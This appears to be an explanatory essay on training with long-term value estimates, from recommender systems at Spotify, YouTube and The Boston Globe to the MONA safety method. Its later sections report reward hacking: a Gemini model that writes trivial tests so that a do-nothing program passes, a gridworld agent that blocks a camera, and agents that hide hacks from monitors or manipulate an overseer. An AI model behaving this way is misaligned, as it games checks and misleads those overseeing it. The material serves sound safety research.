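The expected index for a person with background x who receives action a is Q^π(x, a), where π is the policy followed after the early measurements in the historical data. If those measurements include the reward r collected so far, the index equals r + γV^π(s′), where γ = 1 if the outcome is summed to a fixed date without discounting, as it often is. A contextual bandit that receives the index as its reward therefore looks one step ahead, and its greedy choice is one round of policy improvement.

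In the three-state example, the logged policy always took the 3 in B, so an index fitted to its records gives 2.7 for going on from A. If the designer later teaches the agent to go on from B and take the 10 in C, comparability no longer holds because the policy has changed. Going on from A is now worth 8.1, but the index still gives 2.7 until someone refits it on new data.

### When the early measurements miss the difference

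Suppose a news app can send a user one of two notifications. Both get the same clicks, and 60% of past users with that many clicks kept their subscription, so the index is 0.6 for both. But 70% of users stay after the first notification and 50% after the second. A greedy agent that receives the index can't tell them apart. Compared with always sending the first, its retention rate is 10 percentage points lower on average if it picks at random, and 20 points lower if it always picks the second.

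More data of the same kind would not help, because the historical data don't record which notification each user received. A longer horizon would not necessarily help either, because a temporal-difference learner that describes the user only by clicks would also assign 0.6 to both notifications. A Monte Carlo learner would learn 0.7 and 0.5, because it doesn't rely on an estimate for the incomplete state.

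Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error when surrogacy fails. The error is the product of two factors, averaged over the people in the experiment. The first is the part of the action's effect that the early measurements miss. The second is largest when the early measurements carry no information about which action a person received, and zero when they fully determine it. In the notification example they carry no information, so the second factor is 1 and the error is the whole difference of 0.2.

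By contrast, an error from a failure of comparability is small when the action barely changes the early measurements. It also cancels if everyone's outcomes have worsened by the same amount since the historical data were collected, because the effect is a difference between two groups. This matches the earlier result that adding a constant to every state's value estimate changes nothing.

The index can also be higher for the worse action. Athey and colleagues describe a company that uses advertisement clicks to predict purchases. If the historical data contain only informative advertisements, clicks and purchases are correlated. A clickbait advertisement then gets many clicks, and so a high index, without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second measurement would probably reduce the error, since people who click on clickbait may leave quickly.

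Hidden differences between people can cause a similar problem. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which only a newspaper's most dedicated subscribers read certain sections. Suppose 90% of these readers renew, compared with 40% of other subscribers. If an offer gets less dedicated subscribers to read the same sections, their index rises to 0.9, but their chance of renewing may still be 0.4. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a different estimator to handle such hidden variables.

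However, only the order of the predictions matters for choosing actions, as with a Q-function. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes the index also maximizes the true outcome if the index ranks every pair of actions correctly for each kind of person. Predictions of 0.61 and 0.59 for the two notifications would be poor estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, but the agent would still choose correctly.

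A designer can also collect some of the missing information. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) studies a bandit that receives an early measurement after each action and then decides whether to observe the true outcome, which it can do at most B times in T rounds. The method favors observing the true outcome when it would help most in choosing between policies and when the early measurement leaves the most uncertainty.

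They prove that its total loss compared with the best available policy grows at most in proportion to √T × (1 + √(T/B)), for a fixed set of actions and policies. The factor in brackets is 11 if the budget covers one round in 100, and 2 if it covers every round. They also construct a family of two-action problems in which the early measurement doesn't reveal the better action. In these problems, a learner that sees the measurement before deciding whether to observe the outcome can keep its total loss below a fixed limit. If it has to decide beforehand, its worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to T/B. The early measurement is useful even when it can't rank the actions, because it shows which outcomes are worth observing.

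### A test on nine years of employment data

Nobody can check surrogacy and comparability from the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the action and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the index on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. In the late 1980s, GAIN, a California job programme, randomly assigned welfare recipients to receive help or not, and researchers followed them for nine years.

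The Riverside site served as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it, and their long-term outcomes were hidden. The historical data came from 13,725 people at three other sites, and the record of who had received help was removed. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

The programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The table compares two ways to estimate this effect early, by assuming that the average effect so far will continue or by using the surrogate index.

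| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme worked well at first and then faded, so the average effect so far overstated its long-term effect. That average took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the true figure. The index was close to it after six quarters, because people at the other sites with similar early histories had shown how much of an early gain usually lasts.

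This result is especially encouraging for comparability, because Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly while the other sites put more weight on training, and the participants' backgrounds differed too. But it comes from a single programme, and the researchers needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests.

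With three or fewer quarters of data, knowing who had received help still improved predictions of the long-term outcome, which suggests that surrogacy failed. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of test can mislead, because if a hidden variable affects both the early measurements and the outcome, the test can show a link between action and outcome that isn't causal.

### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

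The GAIN test estimated the effect of one programme. Yang and colleagues used an index to choose an action for each person, in two experiments with digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. The newspaper wanted to know who should get a temporary discount to maximize revenue over three years. The early measurements were each subscriber's revenue and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections over six months.

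The first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers. In August 2018, 806 of them had their price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. A policy fitted to the index would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. Its estimated gain over three years was $40 per subscriber compared with giving no discounts (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including a thank-you email and a gift card. The estimated gain was $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50). The team estimates that the two experiments together gained $4 million to $5 million. These figures are predictions from the index, not three years of observed revenue, so they depend on the conditions they are meant to support already holding.

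In a separate check after 18 months, the team fitted one policy to the newspaper's actual 18-month revenue and another to an index that predicted this revenue from the first six months. The index policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a moderate loss. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers. Policies fitted directly to revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts.

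The index failed when it used only the first month of data, because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. In terms of states, the measurement came too early to capture what the action had changed.

### Podcasts at Spotify

Maystre and colleagues applied the same idea to recommendations that take months to pay off. Spotify's existing system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to start. Their system instead gives each unfamiliar podcast the score

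chance that the user listens × (1 + expected number of later days on which the user returns)

The score is the expected number of days the user will listen to the show over about two months. A podcast with a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days scores 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, while one with a 5% chance and 9 return days scores 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 0.5. The old system would choose the first podcast, but the new one chooses the second.

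The model predicts return days using data from past users who discovered each show anywhere in the app. Using it for home screen recommendations requires surrogacy, the assumption here that someone who finds a show through a banner will return as often as a similar person who found it by searching. The model's predictions also depend on Spotify's other recommendations. The team notes that suggesting a new show may be valuable only if later recommendations bring it up again. They describe the method as one policy improvement step on one part of the existing system.

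The first test gave each user a single recommendation on the home screen and followed them for 60 days. The tested policies did not all choose the same show for 63% of users. Among these users, the long-term system raised listening time for the recommended show by 81% and the number of days with a listen by 32%, compared with the old system. Fewer users started the recommended show, as expected from a system that no longer maximizes first listens. The predicted return days matched the observed ones almost perfectly, which supports the surrogacy assumption in this setting.

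The 81% figure counts only listening to the recommended show, so some of that time may have come at the expense of other podcasts. A second test addressed this by changing the order of a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks and measuring all podcast listening. In the eighth week, users of the new system listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered shows rose by 6.2%. The gains built up over many weeks, so a shorter test would have underestimated them.

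Maystre and colleagues also explain why they didn't fit a model to each user's total listening. One recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening, and the rest of the variation is noise. On data from the first test, the standard error of a recommendation's estimated value was over 350 times larger when the estimate was based on total listening than when they used their own method. The estimate based on total listening would therefore need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise. Their own estimate is precise because it ignores effects on other shows. If those effects matter, it is biased, and more data can't correct the bias.

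### Videos at YouTube

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, train the value estimate on its own predictions instead of on finished outcomes. Their method, SlateQ, estimates a long-term value separately for each video in a recommended list (a slate). This works if the user picks at most one video from each list and only the chosen video affects what happens next.

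The live system learned by SARSA, an on-policy counterpart of Q-learning whose target uses what the system actually recommended on the next visit, so it estimated Q^π for the current recommender. It ranked videos by the chance of a click times the long-term value, without planning. Because visits can be hours or weeks apart, it discounted by elapsed time instead of by the number of visits.

For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users received these recommendations, while a control group received recommendations from the production system, which ranked videos by predicted immediate engagement. The two models had the same inputs and network structure, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of changing what the model predicted. Engagement was consistently and significantly higher with SlateQ. The paper plots the increase but doesn't state its size in the text.

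### Newer uses

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a framework at Pinterest that trains recommendation models on signals called downstream rewards. The main tests ran the new models on 1.5% of home feed traffic for three to four weeks, and the paper reports statistically significant results on the metrics it lists. One metric, the number of successful sessions, correlates with weekly active users and with the number of active days in the past two weeks.

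That correlation is weaker evidence than a measured effect on retention. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a measurement can predict the outcome well and still lead to a poor policy, because predicting who will stay differs from predicting what will make them stay.

*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) includes long-term outcomes in a bandit's reward more directly. The reward is a weighted sum of gains over a standard catalog in short-term engagement, revenue, and an early measurement that the company found to be closely related to long-term retention. Comparing with the standard catalog doesn't change the order of a user's options. But the company sets the weights by its business priorities, whereas a surrogate index would estimate them from past outcomes, so the total is a value estimate only if the weights happen to match how much each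 measurement contributes to long-term value.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on how companies run experiments, describes an even simpler practice called an "autosurrogate". A company takes the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as its estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric. In the GAIN data, a factor of about 0.55 would have turned the six-quarter average of 11.7 into the correct 6.4. This can be a sensible way to forecast the size of an effect. But multiplying every option's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so an agent rewarded with an autosurrogate makes the same choices as one rewarded with the raw short-term metric. For the agent's choices to account for long-term effects, the factor would have to differ between actions, as the expected number of return days differs between podcasts.

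### Comparison with full long-horizon training

The tests at Spotify and YouTube are good evidence that choosing greedily on a long-term estimate can beat choosing greedily on an immediate one. Neither test included a group of users who got recommendations from an agent trained to find the best policy over many steps, so we can't tell from them how much a further round of improvement would add. The *Boston Globe* check compared the index with real 18-month revenue, but both policies made only one decision per subscriber.

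The closest comparison comes from Ie and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, which measured average engagement per session for several methods. All the methods in the table assembled each list one video at a time.

| Method | Average engagement per session |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 159.2 |
| Greedy on immediate engagement | 166.3 |
| Greedy on SARSA values (one improvement step) | 172.1 |
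| Q-learning | 172.9 |
| Q-learning, with the best possible lists during training | 173.8 |

The single step achieved 77 to 88% of Q-learning's gain over immediate engagement. The ranking was less clear when the simulated users chose videos differently from how the methods assumed. One version of Q-learning then scored 166.5, slightly below SARSA's 166.8, and another scored 167.5. Ie and colleagues attribute the reversal to Q-learning using the wrong user model throughout training, whereas SARSA uses it only to build the lists.

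A company that regularly retrains on its latest data also goes beyond one step of policy improvement. Ie and colleagues point out that repeatedly training and deploying SARSA models approximates policy iteration. The same would apply to a surrogate index if the company refitted it after each change of policy. This is slow for a three-year outcome, because it takes three years to collect a full record of how people fare under the new policy.

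## Does zero-discount training still keep an AI system short-sighted?

Recommender systems can use a zero discount because the learned value estimate already covers the long term, so the agent only has to pick the highest score. Some AI safety researchers want a zero discount because they hope that a system that gets no credit for later rewards won't learn long plans that its designers can't check.

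Ordinary long-horizon training credits an action with whatever reward follows it, including reward the designers never meant to give. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps that must work together.

Suppose the reward of 10 in state C of the three-state example is such a mistake. A faulty sensor reports a success that never happened, and the overseer (whoever scores the agent's actions) doesn't know about the fault and believes C is worth nothing. If a long-horizon agent with γ = 0.9 tries the route once, it gets the 10, and training passes the credit back to the two earlier moves, so the agent learns to go to C.

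Now suppose a zero-discount agent receives the immediate reward plus the discounted value that the overseer expects from the next state. In B, it compares 3 for stopping with 0 for going on, so it takes the 3. In A, it compares 2 with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it goes on to B. The agent looks as far ahead as the overseer does, and it avoids the fault even though nobody has noticed it. But if it started in C, it would take the 10, because the faulty reward comes immediately and a zero discount doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking.

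Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect a single step to be easier to judge. It gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer, and the designer can choose how large it is. Over many steps, an agent can reach situations that no human has seen, and its early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones.

The usual remedy for reward hacking is to change the reward, which works only if someone notices the hacking. Adding a monitor to the reward can make matters worse, because a long-horizon agent may learn to hide the hacking instead of stopping it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

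### Every approval function is the Q* of some reward

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training with a zero discount has no clear safety benefit. To train a useful agent this way, the overseer has to give each action an approval score, M(s, a), based on how much it will help in the long run. If M is the Q* of some reward, then by the Bellman argument the zero-discount agent acts like a long-horizon agent trained on that reward. Ngo pointed out that any M the overseer chooses is the Q* of some reward.

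The reward in question is:

R = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

The second term is 0 if the episode has ended. The proof takes three steps.

1. The Q* of the reward R has to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, Q(s, a) = E[R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].
2. Put M in place of Q on the right-hand side. The term that R subtracts is exactly the term that the equation adds, so they cancel and leave M(s, a). M therefore satisfies the equation.
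3. For γ below 1, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the equation has only one solution. M is therefore the Q* of R.

We can test this by assigning arbitrary approval scores in the three-state example and converting them into rewards at γ = 0.9, as the table shows.

| State | Action | Approval M | 0.9 × best M in next state | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
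| A | go on | 1 | 3.6 | −2.6 |
| B | take 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | go on | 0 | 5.4 | −5.4 |
| B | wait | 2 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| C | take 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | quit | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A zero-discount agent that receives M stops in A and B and quits in C, and a long-horizon agent that receives R does the same. In A, for example, the long-horizon agent earns 5 by stopping, while going on and then stopping in B earns it −2.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.

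Ngo concluded that both ways of training reward the same kinds of thinking. If planning helps a long-horizon agent reach high rewards, it also helps a zero-discount agent work out which action has the highest Q*. Setting the discount to zero therefore doesn't make an approval function that encodes a dangerous long-term goal any safer.

The proof uses no facts about M, though, so it can't show that a particular approval function encodes a dangerous goal. An overseer could fill in the table at random, and the result would still be the Q* of some reward. The reduction shows that a zero discount alone doesn't make behaviour short-sighted. To learn which goal the agent will pursue, we need to know how the overseer chose the scores.

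The conversion also has little practical use, because a designer needs M before they can compute R. Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, made this point in reply to Ngo. M already measures how good each action is, but a long-horizon agent that receives R has to work that out again from the rewards.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own scores. If an agent could act today to raise every reward it gets from tomorrow on, a long-horizon agent would have a reason to do so, while a zero-discount agent would gain nothing today. Ngo accepted this difference but doubted that it matters much in practice. He argued that, with basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to tamper with its training by accident, so one that does probably already intended to. He therefore thought the important task was to prevent that intention from forming.

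### Does a mistake stay where it is?

Shah agreed with much of Ngo's argument. His main defence of zero-discount training was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval probably won't. Under a simple reward, such as points for each berry collected, a capable long-horizon agent gains by acquiring resources and stopping anyone from switching it off. An agent that depends on approval gains from such steps only if the overseer approves of them.

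This can't be true when the errors are small everywhere. The bounds in the section on wrong estimates give the same worst-case loss, 2ε/(1 − γ), whether every reward or every Q* score is off by up to ε. The difference appears when one score is badly wrong and the others are right.

For example, if the faulty 10 in C is an error in the reward, it changes what a long-horizon agent does in A and B, because training passes the credit back. If it is an error in the approval for that single action, it changes only what a zero-discount agent does in C, which the agent never reaches because it still takes the 3 in B.

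Ngo's answer applies to this example too. An overseer's scores for different steps depend on one another. If the overseer believes that the 10 is a real success, they will also score continuing from B at 9 and from A at 8.1. By choosing these scores, the overseer passes credit for reaching C back to the earlier steps, so the zero-discount agent will walk to C like the other one. In Ngo's view, any approval good enough to train a capable agent will work like this, because the overseer has to predict where each action leads and judge the result.

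The disagreement was therefore largely about whether an overseer can judge actions without predicting their consequences. Shah thought so, because people often act on habits and rules without calculating outcomes, and because he expected overseers to have help that makes them more capable than the agent they train. Ngo was also considering such overseers, but he doubted that approval would be the best way to use them.

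### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

A zero discount determines how training assigns credit, but not how the trained system arrives at its choice. A system that gets Q* as its reward does best if it estimates Q* accurately, and thinking through the consequences is one way to do that. The experiments on look-ahead inside chess networks give some evidence that this happens.

Ngo and Shah agreed that short-sighted training probably doesn't lead to short-sighted thinking. The system may well be able to plan, so any safety benefit must come from which plans the training rewards.

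A system can also have goals that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. In a post about their method, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that reasons about its own goals and takes a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Zero-discount training doesn't rule this out, even though it doesn't reward it. They call this a reasonable concern and credit it largely to discussions such as Ngo's.

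### What MONA optimizes

In each state, MONA trains an agent to choose the action with the highest sum of the instantaneous reward rᴵ and the overseer's approval rᴬ:

chosen action = the a that maximizes rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The training code cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the rewards, and applies a standard policy gradient method.

Farquhar and colleagues prove three results about this objective. Two of them, about how well the agent can do, follow from arguments in earlier sections.

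- **Ideal approval gives the best policy.** If the approval equals the expected V* of the next state, the sum of the two rewards is Q*, so the agent's choices are optimal over the long run. (The paper leaves out the discount here. With γ below 1, the approval has to be γ times V*.)
- **An expert's values give at least the expert's return.** If the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy π, the agent acts greedily on Q^π. By the policy improvement theorem, it does at least as well as the expert from every state.

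The second result compares MONA with imitation. In the three-state example, a perfect imitator of the logged policy gets 2.35 from A, while a MONA agent whose approval is based on that policy's values gets 2.7. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as zero steps of improvement on the expert and MONA as one step.

Both results measure success by the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. If the 10 in C comes from a broken sensor, V* still includes it, so approval based on V* sends the agent to C. Approval that is ideal in the theorem's sense can therefore teach the agent to hack the reward. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, another of the paper's lead authors, the podcast host Daniel Filan noted that paying the agent the Q-function of the actual reward is the same as normal reinforcement learning.

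### Which parts of the future the agent has a reason to control

The third result concerns incentives and uses a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decision, the states of the world and the rewards as points joined by arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to a reward that counts in its objective.

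In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts, and the present action affects those rewards through the states that follow. Under MONA, only the present step's reward and approval count. Later states can't affect either, so the agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

The agent has an incentive to control its approval, because it gains if it can persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this.

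The results about ideal approval and about incentives are compatible. An agent can make the best long-run choices without having an incentive to influence later states, because the incentive result concerns what the agent's training signal depends on, not which actions it takes. With approval based on V*, the MONA agent and the long-horizon agent may act identically, but only the long-horizon agent's training uses what actually happens next.

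We can tell the two agents apart by changing the world without telling the overseer. Suppose the 10 in C is genuine and the approval is based on V*, so both agents go to C. Now suppose a fault makes a new action that pays 100 appear if the agent waits three times in a row in B. From B, this route is worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9, far more than the 9 for going on to C.

Both agents may find the route by chance while exploring. The long-horizon agent's training then credits each wait, and the agent learns to wait. The zero-discount agent still gets 8.1 for waiting and 9 for going on, however often it has seen the 100. If it happens to wait three times, it takes the 100, but training doesn't credit the waits for it. Its behaviour changes only if the overseer learns about the fault and decides waiting is a good idea.

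This protection also prevents the agent from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. If the 100 were a legitimate reward, the MONA agent would still miss it.

The theorem covers the agent's incentives but doesn't guarantee its behaviour. If the first step of a hack happens to look best to the overseer for some other reason, the agent takes it. A shorter horizon also doesn't always lead to lower reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that optimizes one step gets the best possible return of 91, while an agent that optimizes two steps gets −91. They can't prove that short horizons rule out any class of reward hacks, but they argue that an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by optimizing for it.

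### Writing the tests for your own code

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten test cases, and another copy of the model scores them for validity and correctness. It then writes the program and gets a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. No reward measures whether the tests cover the problem well.

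Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. Both versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also gave credit to the tests. The score for the tests served as the approval, because good tests help only indirectly with the goal of correct code.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it repeated the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

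The model with ordinary training got a higher measured reward, but the MONA model did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen in training. Both models tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't due to its model never finding the hack.

Gemini had already learned to solve such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also penalized long programs, partly to discourage a single-step hack in which the program lists the expected answer for every test. The hack still appeared sometimes, and MONA does not protect against it.

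In the interview, Filan asked why the MONA model doesn't write trivial tests. A rater that looked only at correctness would give full marks to a correct but trivial test. Lindner answered that the rater probably also prefers more comprehensive tests, though its instructions mention only correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, but Lindner expected that even then the model would not start out writing trivial tests and training would not push it towards them.

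This limits what the experiment shows. Removing the credit from the second step takes away the model's reason to prefer trivial tests, but a reason to prefer good ones has to come from the approval or from the model's existing habits. Lindner considers the imperfect rater a fair model of a human who can't judge the tests fully but finds ten identical ones odd. If preparing a hack lowers approval even slightly, zero-discount training will discourage it.

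### A camera in a gridworld

The second experiment allows longer plans. An agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first, for 2 points.

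Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, and used that policy's values as the approval. This approval is ideal in a different sense from the theorem's, because it comes from the intended reward rather than the one the agent receives.

They then varied the agent's horizon from one step to the full 50, and added random noise to the approval.

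- With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.
- With noisy approval, the one-step agent performed the task less consistently, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.
- With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. But it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

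The noise goes into the value function before training starts, so the error is fixed and can do more harm than an overseer's fresh mistakes on each visit.

The method for setting an intermediate horizon of M steps may affect these results. The paper's formula sums the instantaneous rewards over M steps and adds the approval once, at the end. Its appendix describes a simpler procedure for the gridworld, which adds the approval to the reward and then plans over M steps. If this procedure adds the approval at every step, agents with longer horizons count the same future several times, so their behaviour reflects this repeated counting as well as the longer horizon.

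Further tests on the same grid used four boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, designers could allow a longer horizon without hacking. In practice, nobody knows how many steps the simplest hack needs, so Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing a conservative horizon.

In another test, the team took an agent that already blocked the camera every time and trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This is better evidence about incentives than the other gridworld results, because an agent that starts out hacking can't avoid the hack by never discovering it. The team ran this test three times and showed the best run, but reported that all three were similar.

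### From predicted to observed outcomes

The theorem about incentives assumes that the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. If it does, the diagram gains an arrow from a later state to the approval, and the agent again has a reason to control that state. The paper describes six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | What the agent can gain from |
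|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Actions that would help the overseer carry out their own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Actions whose usefulness the overseer can see |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Actions that the predictor expects to score well, including hacks that it foresees but doesn't report |
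| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real world, and the result sets the approval | Hacks that the overseer might complete without realizing it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the result sets the approval | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

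The main experiments with language models used the second method. In a separate test, multi-step reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each episode and used the result as the approval.

The policy gradient theorem implies that the zero-discount agent in the last row follows the same gradient on average as a long-horizon agent. So a designer can't tell from the discount factor alone whether the agent has an incentive to hack over several steps.

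A learned value function can have the same effect less visibly. Once the agent has reached the faulty 10 by chance, its critic passes the credit back to C and B, even if the actor learns only from one-step TD errors and so appears short-sighted. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not count as approval any step-by-step reward that designers work out backwards from outcomes. The outcome predictors in the previous section fail this test too, since companies fit them to actual outcomes.

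Ngo described a halfway option in which the overseer waits until the end of an episode and then scores every action. This makes the overseer's job much easier. If an agent sends an email, for example, it's hard to tell right away whether that was a good idea, but the reply may make it clear. However, if the agent has misled the overseer by the end of the episode, the overseer will approve of every step that led to that point, so the agent gets credit for the whole plan.

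### What if the overseer imagines the result?

Even when approval is based only on predictions, a hack planned for later can affect the reward an agent gets now. Ngo's example is an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the agent plans to fill the book with pro-AI propaganda, and the overseer imagines it in enough detail to be swayed, they will approve of the first paragraph and so reward the plan.

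The overseer could avoid this by predicting in less detail. But Ngo thought such an overseer couldn't train the agent to do tasks that depend on detail, such as building a rocket, where early work on a bolt is useful only if the bolt fits months later. He therefore expected that approval precise enough to make the agent competitive would usually also be precise enough to reinforce the manipulation.

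Lindner conceded in the interview with Filan that a manipulative policy can be optimal under MONA. He argued that training is much less likely to find it, because the argument for manipulation starts with an agent that already plans to mislead the overseer. An agent without such a plan changes in small steps, and the first steps towards manipulation usually look odd or useless to the overseer.

Filan replied that small steps might be enough if the overseer's judgement goes wrong gradually. He suggested that MONA works at both ends of a scale of knowledge and fails in the middle. The faulty 10 in C shows the cases:

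- An overseer who doesn't foresee the 10 scores going on from B at 0, and the agent takes the 3.
- An overseer who foresees the 10 and knows that it comes from a broken sensor also scores going on at 0.
- An overseer who foresees the 10 but doesn't know about the sensor scores going on at 9, and the agent goes to C.

Lindner thought the middle case was rare when a person imagines how an action will turn out, because someone who can predict a result usually also sees how it comes about. He agreed that it could occur in a prediction market, since some traders may bet on a high score without caring how the agent gets it.

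In another case Filan gave, the agent hands the work to something that optimizes on its own, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer can check that the program or company has the right instructions and predict that it will follow them, but can't foresee how. Lindner replied that the overseer has then approved in advance anything that achieves the stated result, which reintroduces the outcome reward. He had no general rule for avoiding this.

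### What the agent gives up

If the reward is correct, MONA can at best match ordinary training, which optimizes the return directly. In 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because human overseers would not have seen its value in advance.

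Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was too pessimistic. Lee didn't dismiss the move, and thought about it for a long time. Some opening moves that programs discovered look bad at first, but a human can see why they are good after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead might approve of them.

For a similar reason, Lindner hopes that an agent that receives his approval could end up with better ideas than his own. He finds it much easier to recognize a good research proposal than to think of one. The theorem about experts supports this, but it guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the expert. Filan proposed testing how much better an agent can do by training a Go program with MONA, using the value estimates of a strong amateur, and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

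Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose strategies humans can no longer evaluate, and for special cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they considered detectable and fixable.

### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The approval in the gridworld came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and no designer has such a policy for a real problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, starts to test a learned overseer instead.

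Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training. He then trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour. One predicts how likely an action is to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicts how likely it is to be part of the hack. The approval for an action is the difference between the two predictions. The table compares his best learned overseer with the released results.

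| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never hacked the reward, but it rarely did the task either. Its 0% hacking rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath raises this problem and suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behaviour.

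Heath's training runs were also very short, lasting between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run used 1,536. Most settings had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences between them. Heath notes that longer training with the same kind of overseer might produce an agent that does the task, or one that blocks the camera again.
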